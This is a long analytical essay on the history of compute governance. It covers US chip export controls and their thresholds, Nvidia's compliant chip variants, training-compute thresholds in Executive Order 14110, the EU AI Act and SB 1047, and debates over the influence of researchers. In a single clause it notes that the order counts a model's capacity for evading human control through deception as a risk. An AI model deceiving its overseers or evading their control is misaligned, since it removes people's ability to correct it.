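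Chips can also be withheld. A chip that one developer is using is unavailable to another, and a seller can refuse to ship it. Economists call these properties rivalry and excludability. By contrast, a thief who copies a dataset leaves the owner's copy intact, and a published algorithm is available to everybody. In *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, Heim names rivalry, excludability and quantifiability as the properties that make compute unusual. Withholding chips is less effective when developers can rent access to them. Anderljung and Carlier noted that international export rules covered certain advanced chips but not cloud services running on them.

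Talent is rival too, because a researcher can't work full-time for two laboratories. But people can resign, emigrate and share what they know, and they object to being controlled. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and Flynn feared that limits on whom they could work with would drive the best ones elsewhere.

Compute can also be counted, as OpenAI had shown. A rule written in terms of 10,000 chips or 10^26 FLOP has a fairly definite meaning. Algorithmic insight has no comparable unit, and the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its quality. However, a compute count measures only the effort put into a model, and a harmless model may need as much compute as a dangerous one.

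Finally, few companies make the hardware. Production depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. One firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines, and Flynn put its output at a few dozen a year, priced at $116 million each. Chip factories such as TSMC's use these machines to make chips designed by Nvidia and others. Most AI chips go into data centres, many owned by large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which rent out the chips to developers.

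A government can intervene at any of these points. Blocking a lithography machine limits a whole country's chip production, but only years later, while a cloud provider can cut off one customer the same day. In a later interview (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*), Heim explained that cloud providers mostly see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because encryption hides the work itself. He thought even this information would help a lot. Anderljung and Carlier cautioned that the riskiest developers may own their chips, in which case only the hardware companies deal with them.

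### Three uses and many open questions

Heim's reading list divides compute governance into monitoring, restricting and promoting access. His 2021 series emphasised restriction. He reported more agreement on the goal of keeping compute from less cautious developers than he found elsewhere in AI governance, but no agreement on concrete policies. He also thought it somewhat likely that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly "within the next decades", and the United States did so about a year later.

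Heim wrote the series in roughly 300 hours, less than eight full-time weeks, to test whether the subject suited him. By 2023 he was researching compute governance at GovAI and was the field's best-known spokesman. If the field was neglected, a newcomer with the right technical background should have been able to reach the front of it very quickly. Heim's career fits that expectation, though it is only one case.

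For policy questions, Heim referred readers to a list by Anderljung and Carlier. They asked what kinds of monitoring are technically feasible at a reasonable cost, whether monitoring would invade customers' privacy, whether to start with cloud providers or chip companies, and how a government could tell that providers were complying. They also asked whether customers would switch providers. When Amazon dropped the social network Parler in early 2021, Parler was back online with another provider a month later, and Anderljung suspected that a richer customer would have needed less time.

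In one entry, Anderljung and Carlier describe unpublished work by Shahar Avin that resembles later law. Avin suggested a sliding scale on which developers with more compute would face more checks. Those with large amounts would have to report what they used it for, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator could make spot checks. Governments began to adopt training-compute thresholds two years later, although these apply to a single training run, while Avin's scale apparently applied to the compute a developer had access to.

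Compute funds raised a different question, which was why academics should get computing time rather than money to spend as they chose. Governments can buy computing time in bulk, and university rules may stop researchers from spending millions on chips. But academics gain most from citations, and many might get more of them by hiring another researcher than by using more computing power.

### Better data on training runs

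Most of Heim's own open questions in the main text of the series were about measurement. Developers rarely published how much compute they had used or what it cost, and few researchers studied the trends. He wanted someone to separate the growth in compute due to better hardware from the growth due to higher spending.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues compiled a larger dataset of 123 notable systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found that compute had grown much more slowly than OpenAI had reported.

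| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs, 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | about 12× | 11 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, before 2010 | about 20 months | 1.5× | 5.5 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, since about 2010 | about 6 months | 4× | 20 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models since late 2015 | about 10 months | 2.3× | 33 months |

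The differences affect how soon a model would cross a legal threshold. If a legislator sets the limit at ten times the largest existing training run, the first model will cross it in 11 months on OpenAI's trend and in 33 months on the slowest recent trend. Before this dataset, a drafter would have had little basis for choosing between those figures.

### Early doubts

The main technical concern was that better algorithms would make compute matter less. Hwang raised it in 2018, warning that methods for learning from fewer examples might reduce the need for computing power, and that fear of losing access to chips might speed up research into them. OpenAI's post lists important results that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. That work used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total compute.

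*AI and Efficiency* (2020), by OpenAI's Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet than its creators had used in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about four and a half years. A fixed compute threshold would then fail to cover some models as capable as those it was meant to regulate.

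Hwang answered his own doubt by saying that such methods might help only in particular domains, and that large amounts of compute would probably still be needed. Heim accepted that his expectations for publicly funded research would change if algorithms turned out to drive progress more than compute did. In the 2023 interview he gave a fuller answer, saying that compute at the frontier was doubling every six months, faster than efficiency was improving, so the biggest developers would reach dangerous capabilities first and everyone else would follow some years later. This is a reasonable defence of compute governance as a way to gain time, but it also implies that controlling chips will not keep any particular capability scarce permanently.

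The other doubt was about the power of large companies. Hwang expected that as developers replaced scarce data with simulation, which needs more computing, companies such as Google and Facebook would extend their lead into new industries. Compute governance could make this worse, because it works best when a few companies control the hardware and relies on some of them to monitor their customers. Anderljung and Carlier count a concentrated supply chain as an advantage, because fewer companies and countries have to agree.

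As a partial answer, they proposed public computing power. Governments would build their own data centres, which might weaken the large providers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and Heim's series make related arguments for funding academics. None of these proposals limits what a government could do with control over compute, a question that got much less attention than the companies' power.

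### How many people were writing

No one counted the researchers working on compute policy in these years. A rough substitute is to count the people named as authors on compute policy works in Heim's reading list and the GovAI list, leaving out works that only measure trends and broad reports where hardware is one topic among many.

By this count, there was one person in 2018, Hwang. In 2020 there were six: Khan and Flynn at CSET, two people who wrote a joint comment by Microsoft and OpenAI on export controls, and two advocates of a US research cloud. In 2022 there were about a dozen, including Heim and Anderljung. Three of them wrote in response to the October export controls, so part of the growth followed government action.

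These figures are a minimum. The lists give only one name for many author teams, and they reflect what two or three people at GovAI had read. They omit ITIF's work on chips and the trade lawyers who advised chip companies. The figures also don't measure full-time staff, since several of the authors also worked on other subjects.

The group was also closely connected. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a GovAI report on the US government's tools for shaping AI, had eight authors, including Khan, and thanked Flynn, Matheny and Brundage for comments. In June 2021, Anderljung and Carlier still directed anyone interested in compute governance to just Anderljung, Brundage, Avin and Khan.

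## 2022 to 2024: the United States restricts AI chip exports

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Washington security think tank CSIS called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. Only about a dozen people were writing on compute policy that year, so the rule is the best available case for studying whether a small group of researchers can influence a government.

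### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. BIS gave the examples of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying by bit length avoids the flaw in plain FLOP counts that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had pointed out. The second threshold was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

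Heim told Wiblin and Harris that processing power alone would have been a poor test for which chips to restrict, because it would have covered gaming chips immediately and perhaps a MacBook within five years. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so a fast interconnect is a fair sign that a chip is meant for a data centre.

BIS would normally refuse a licence. It also claimed authority over chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which was essential because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

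BIS separately restricted supercomputers, which it defined as systems capable of 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips would reach that speed. The control also covered some less powerful chips if the exporter knew they were going into such a machine.

BIS added certain chipmaking machines to its control list. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, that the exporter knew would help make advanced chips at a Chinese plant. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly 16 nanometres or smaller. US citizens and residents needed a licence to support such production even if it involved no American goods. BIS reviewed applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the US or allied countries.

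BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It also said that China was removing the barriers between civilian and military industry under a policy of "military-civil fusion", which made it hard for a seller to know where a chip would end up. BIS gave this as its reason for restricting the whole country and not only its army.

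One member of the public objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. In a reply published with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that this was true of some weapons, but said that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, depended on advanced chips. The argument about supercomputers is stronger than the one about weapons because, as Heim pointed out, the restricted chips use too much power for a tank or a rocket.

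### Three chips and two formulas

The A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, giving it a processing score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the threshold. Its interconnect runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the threshold for interconnect speed. BIS seems to have set both thresholds to cover this chip.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which has the same processing score but an interconnect of 400 GB/s. The A800 needed no licence under the chip test because a chip had to reach both thresholds. Nvidia also made the H800, a similar variant of its newer H100, which has a processing score of about 15,800. Nvidia had a strong motive to keep selling to China, where it had been expecting $400 million in quarterly sales, according to Fortune (2023).

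Heim estimated that the slower interconnect would lengthen training by 10%, or perhaps 30% at most. On that estimate, a training run of 100 days on A100s would take 110 to 130 days on A800s, which a serious developer would accept. He thought the slowdown should perhaps be tenfold. He also saw that the problem would grow, because Nvidia could raise processing speed without limit as long as the interconnect stayed slow.

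In October 2023, BIS acknowledged that chips outside the rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the interconnect test and introduced two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 reflects that each step counts as two operations. For the A100, this gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, as before. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area includes only parts made with modern transistor designs.

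For data-centre chips, the new thresholds created two levels of control:

- **Licence needed.** TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Notice needed.** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The seller notifies BIS before exporting to China, and BIS has 25 days to object.

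BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a designer cut an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be about 6.0 and it would need a licence. Cutting the A100 into four would reduce each chip's TPP to 1,248, which is below the lowest TPP threshold and therefore outside the control. The buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, making training slower and more expensive.

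Nvidia responded to the new limits with the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the level at which notice might be needed. Its die is as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, also below the relevant threshold of 3.2. Because BIS no longer used interconnect speed as a criterion, Nvidia could give the H20 a faster interconnect than the A100's.

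| Chip | Processing score (TPP) | Interconnect | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | Allowed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

Rhodium Group's *All In* interpreted the revision as a signal to chip designers not to bother making high-performance chips for China, because "the rules will catch up." Nvidia nonetheless launched the H20 by the end of 2023, according to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024.

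Still, the revision hurt Chinese developers much more than the first rule had. It takes almost seven H20s to match the raw processing power of one H100, whereas one H800 was enough. The gap is smaller for running a finished model, which depends heavily on memory speed, because the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The formula does not include memory.

### From CSET to the White House

The first argument that researchers shaped the 2022 rule is that its content resembles their advice. CSET had recommended strict controls on chipmaking equipment since 2019, and BIS adopted them. BIS later described its targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but China did not make, which is very close to CSET's reasoning about bottlenecks.

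The BIS controls matched CSET's recommendations less closely on chips. CSET had wanted equipment controls first and only targeted limits on chips, but BIS restricted the most advanced chips for every buyer in China. BIS put its equipment list into force first, but only two weeks before the chip restrictions. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the policy in the opposite order, starting with chips, then moving to the tools that make them and then to the components of those tools.

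The case rests more on people, since several CSET staff members joined the Biden administration in 2021. Jason Matheny, the founding director, took senior White House posts on technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, ran the technology directorate of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* gives his eventual title as Deputy Assistant to the President and Coordinator for Technology and National Security. Saif Khan, whose supply chain papers most closely resemble the rule, also joined the NSC. So at least one of the six people identifiable as writing on compute policy in 2020 was working at the White House when the rule came out.

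Holding a relevant job doesn't prove influence, but Alan Estevez, who took charge of BIS in the spring of 2022, described the White House's role to WIRED for *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. White House officials began contacting him soon after he arrived, and Chhabra and Matheny met him over breakfast. Matheny left in July to run the RAND Corporation, so the breakfast took place at least three months before the rule. By Estevez's account, the initiative came from the White House.

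Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to making the strategy happen. Estevez said he and Chhabra "argued all the time", but not about the general direction. WIRED wrote that scholars with a new vision often join a government but rarely see their ideas "put swiftly into action".

These accounts are good evidence of who pushed for the controls, but weaker evidence of where the ideas came from, since Chhabra had worked on China policy before CSET existed and might have wanted the same controls without it. The witnesses were also recalling their own or their colleagues' work several years later. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic and still argues for strong export controls.

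Two other accounts add less evidence than they appear to. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, presents technical understanding, more than passion or lobbying, as what drives chip policy. Buchanan came from CSET and advised the White House on AI, so one would expect him to hold this view. In *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, Slesinger pictured a small, fast team, probably in the White House, driving the rule. That fits Estevez's memory well, but Slesinger, a former government employee, said he had no inside knowledge and was guessing.

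The thresholds themselves may have come from elsewhere. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before the 2022 rule and worked closely with one of those committees on the 2023 formula. GovAI's compute researchers seem to have been less involved. When Wiblin asked Heim in 2023 about the motives for the rule, Heim referred to the published document, as an outside reader would.

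### The longer campaign against Chinese technology firms

Nearly every part of the October rule had a precedent that owed little or nothing to AI policy research. In February 2015, BIS put four Chinese institutions involved with supercomputers on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The reason, quoted in the 2022 rule, was that one of them had used American processors in two supercomputers that BIS believed were used in "nuclear explosive activities". BIS listed more supercomputing organisations in 2019 and 2021, and the 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 entities already on the list.

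In April 2018, BIS cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American parts, including chips, for breaking a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and resumed them only after the Trump administration negotiated a new settlement. The ban was a precedent for the method of the later AI chip controls, but its aim was to punish ZTE for breaking sanctions.

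In August 2018, President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act, which BIS cites as the authority for the October rule. The law let BIS issue rules without first publishing a proposal for comment, and control what US persons do as well as what they ship. Congress had therefore given BIS most of the legal powers it needed four years before BIS used them to restrict AI chips.

Huawei was a much bigger target than ZTE. According to CSIS, Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors in late 2018. Huawei designed its own chips, but TSMC made them. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 extended its authority to foreign-made chips produced with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. In the October 2022 rule, BIS added the 28 entities to the regulation it had written for Huawei and created two similar provisions for advanced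 chips and supercomputers.

The equipment controls have a similar history. In 2018, American officials began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending its most advanced lithography machine to a Chinese customer, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse in 2019. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that "for some reason they really never got around to approving it", without mentioning the American pressure. In December 2020, BIS listed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and made refusal near-automatic for licences to export equipment to it that was needed specifically for chips of 10 nanometres or below. In October 2022, the United States extended a limit of this kind to every Chinese chipmaker.

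On this reading, the rule continued a contest that both the Trump and Biden administrations had pursued. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the doctrine behind it in a speech that Steinfeld (2025) dates to 16 September 2022. He said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

The speech can't have caused the controls, however, because they had already begun. Fortune (2022) reported on 1 September that the government had ordered AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, to stop sending its MI250 chip to China, though AMD could still send the older MI100. Under the October formula, the MI250 scores about 5,800 and the MI100 about 3,000, so officials had probably settled on a threshold near 4,800 by August. Sullivan's remarks are better evidence of the controls' purpose than of their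 origin. BIS later cited them as an example of the administration "previewing policy".

### What the timing can show

By the time CSET opened in January 2019, BIS had cut off ZTE, Congress had passed the export-control law, and American officials were already lobbying the Dutch government. CSET therefore can't have started the policy. US-China relations were so bad by 2022 that some further tightening was likely whoever held the White House jobs.

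But the older campaign doesn't fully explain the form of the rule. Until 2022, BIS had mostly restricted Chinese chip buyers by listing individual offenders. The new rule applied to all of China, defined its target by the performance needed for AI training, and covered both chips and the equipment used to make them. It arrived 21 months after people who had studied these questions took office. Most plausibly, rivalry with China made controls likely, and the former CSET staff made them earlier, more technical and more focused on AI than they would otherwise have been.

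If rivalry alone produced aggressive controls, similar rules should have followed for biotechnology and clean energy, which Sullivan's speech also named as areas where the United States had to lead. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, who republished Slesinger's piece a year after the rule, found no comparable effort in other technologies, and noted that a plan to screen American investment in China had been delayed and narrowed. Schneider attributed the slowdown to the administration's wish to stabilise relations. The United States may also have had the most leverage in chips. The pattern is therefore only slight evidence for the researchers' story.

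Internal documents would give a better idea of how much the former CSET staff mattered. They mattered much less than WIRED's account implies if Commerce Department drafts from before January 2021 already proposed limits on AI chips for all of China, but a great deal if the first such draft came from the NSC in 2021 or 2022 and used CSET's lists of machines. It would also help to know who first suggested the thresholds of 4,800 and 600 GB/s, and what the officials who wanted narrower controls thought they were resisting. Policy after January 2025, when this group had left office, is another test of how much depended on them.

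If the researchers did matter, it was because they were early. A new administration fills its main technology posts within months, and in early 2021 very few candidates knew both semiconductors and AI policy. Even a hundred specialists arriving in 2023 would have been too late to take those posts or change the first rule, although they could have worked on the second.

The interconnect loophole suggests that a larger group would have done better than a small one at the same date. Nvidia needed only to slow down the interconnect on an existing chip, and BIS took a year to respond. More engineers reviewing the thresholds in 2021 might well have spotted the loophole.

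CSET's staff were mostly security analysts, not quite the group that the early claims about neglect had counted. The two groups were connected through funding from Open Philanthropy. A funder that considered AI policy neglected could therefore have contributed to the chip controls even if nobody in the original count worked on them.

### A rule about advantage

Many who called AI policy neglected were worried about catastrophe, including the loss of human control over very capable systems. In its reasons for the 2022 rule, BIS described AI as making China's army and police more effective and did not mention that risk. Chhabra similarly told WIRED that American technology should not help adversaries build AI to use against American troops and infrastructure. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy*, likewise describe the administration's approach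 to China as a framework for strategic competition that also looked towards coexistence.

The 2023 revision moved slightly closer to the researchers' concerns. BIS now wrote of "frontier" models and "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", and feared, as researchers on catastrophic misuse do, that they could help design weapons of mass destruction. But BIS was concerned about China having such models, and the rule did not limit an American company training the same model in the United States.

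In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) treat limiting misuse and competing with other countries as separate goals that governing compute can serve. They suggest a narrower way to pursue the aim of the chip controls, which is to sell China chips that can form fast connections with only a small number of other chips. Such chips, which nobody made in 2024, would be useful for ordinary work but poor for training frontier models.

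Whether the controls reduced catastrophic risk depends largely on how China and the American companies respond. Heim argued in his 2023 interview that the controls leave fewer developers at the frontier and weaken the argument that America can't regulate AI because China won't. He was fairly confident about restricting equipment but called the restriction on chips "more debatable", and would have preferred a treaty. The argument against the controls is that they could fuel the arms race Brundage warned of in 2017, and Sullivan's doctrine of the largest possible lead is close to what Brundage had in mind. If the early researchers helped bring about the chip controls, that risk is part of their influence too.

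## 2023 to 2024: laws and orders adopt training-compute thresholds

On 30 October 2023, a year after the first chip controls, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created the first federal duties for developers of very large models. The order required the Commerce Department to make developers report training runs above a compute threshold. The European Union put a similar threshold in its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. California's legislature put one in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

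*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why lawmakers might use training compute to decide which models to regulate, even though it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires a finished model, and by then someone may have stolen or released it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a rule can require strong security from the first day of training. A cloud provider can also check the amount of compute used without seeing the model or its data.

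The other attraction of a compute threshold is that small developers rarely reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing time costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assume an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and their total implies that the chips run at about 70% of full speed. At a third of full speed, which OpenAI assumed for AlexNet, 10^26 operations would cost about $150 million. Either amount is far more than most start-ups and university departments can afford.

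### Estimating a training run in advance

The standard estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. OpenAI's calculation for AlexNet used the same factors.

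Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well under half the US threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold with a model of this size. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Meta could have calculated these figures as soon as it had chosen N and D.

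### The adopted figures

| Instrument | Threshold | What the developer or owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | The same |
| Executive Order 14110 | Computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | Report its location and computing power |
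| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Test the model and follow a safety and security protocol |

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied its compute thresholds only until the Commerce Department set its own, which the department then had to update regularly. The order's duties were meant for "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by what a model could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, or evading human control through deception. The 2022 chip rule did not mention the second of these risks.

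The cluster threshold was looser than the one for models. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, and such a cluster could in theory complete a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in under 12 days. A company didn't have to report a cluster a tenth of that size, even though such a cluster could complete the same run in under four months.

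In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users. The EU total includes compute used to improve the model after the main training run, such as by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and other companies may repeat it many times.

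California's bill used the same compute threshold as the executive order, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted, but added the cost condition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill also covered anyone who used over 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would have exempted some models above the compute threshold. It would have exempted more each year, because the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

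Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Where the numbers came from

There was little research behind these laws. Heim and Koessler name only four works that discussed governing AI through compute and suggested thresholds, and two came out after the order. The earlier two were a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues on regulating frontier AI and a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim to require large cloud providers to check their customers' identities.

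The order included a version of this idea, limited to foreign customers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require cloud providers to report foreigners who trained very large models, and require foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. Like the chip controls, this part of the order built partly on an older security policy, an order that President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services.

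*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) listed compulsory reporting of training compute among the ways to give governments a view of AI development, but the order already required such reporting. The paper's 19 authors included staff of OpenAI and GovAI, and three of the four people GovAI had directed newcomers to in 2021. The fourth, Khan, had gone to work at the White House, so ideas could easily have reached officials before anyone published them.

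None of this explains why the order used 10^26 FLOP and not, say, 3 × 10^25. Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the language-model company Cohere, reports in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no government had justified its choice. The most likely explanation is that the EU's 10^25 and the order's 10^26 are round numbers on either side of GPT-4's training compute, which was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold covers GPT-4 and comparable models, while the American one covered only models trained with at least about five times as much compute, which nobody was known to have built.

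The EU added a compute threshold late in a long negotiation that began with a 2021 Commission proposal containing none. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for duties on all foundation models, but in November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and preferred codes of conduct. On 8 December, less than six weeks after Biden's order, negotiators agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold may have been as much a political compromise as a technical judgment, because a high one suited governments that wanted to protect European start-ups.

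Hooker thinks the American threshold probably framed the European debate, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on its "signaling power". The dates allow for this, but the EU chose a threshold ten times lower and attached heavier duties to it, so at most it borrowed the method of setting a compute threshold.

### RAND and the funded fellows

The dispute over who influenced the American order began before Biden signed it. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit Open Philanthropy had helped create. Four senators working on AI legislation had Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more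 than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity.

Matheny, CSET's founding director, was RAND's president. In April 2023 a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI systems and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the document wasn't final.

In December 2023, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had also given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order, especially for Section 4, which contains the thresholds. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated this in a hostile letter to Matheny in September 2024. He added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's 2023 Senate testimony. A RAND spokesman had described RAND's role more modestly, saying it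 gave initial recommendations for some provisions.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said licensing would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Open Philanthropy or its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in fellows drafting laws that might benefit their backers. Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that speculation about catastrophe would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

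Open Philanthropy replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden companies that have vast resources and so help smaller rivals. It also said it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. Horizon said it pursued no particular policy goals and did not choose the offices where fellows worked. RAND said its funders could not influence its findings.

RAND's part in the order is better documented than any researcher's part in setting the chip thresholds, because RAND acknowledged making recommendations. But the claim about substantial drafts rests on Politico's reporting, which Cruz cited without adding evidence. His comparison with Alstott's testimony shows that RAND and the White House agreed, but they could have come to agree in several ways. Alstott's April plan was for licences, whereas the order required only reports, so if RAND was pushing for licensing,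 it got much less than it wanted.

The fear of crowding out looks overstated for the order, which also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, and cited the Blueprint. The complaint about entrenchment concerned licensing, and applies less to a reporting duty that small companies were unlikely to face. Stretton's objection is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on whether the resulting policy was good.

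The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House to help write AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

Politico found that supporters and critics of the network agreed that it had grown because Washington had very few staff with technical expertise. 80,000 Hours had said the same in 2019. The shortage also meant that few people in government could challenge the newcomers' advice.

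### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a rough proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to improve its abilities, and greater abilities tend to increase the risk, but each link is imperfect. If, for illustration, each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

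They conclude that a threshold should decide only which models deserve a closer look. Because the measure is crude but easy to apply, it should trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then decide which more demanding safeguards are necessary. The EU already does something similar by requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose, although a user count is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is.

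Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of openly available models, the best scores for models under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion).

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. Falcon 180B trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so the 6ND estimates are 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold difference is still large, and it supports Hooker's point that better data and methods can replace compute. But both models are below every general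 threshold, so the example shows little about which models are most capable. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, replied that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

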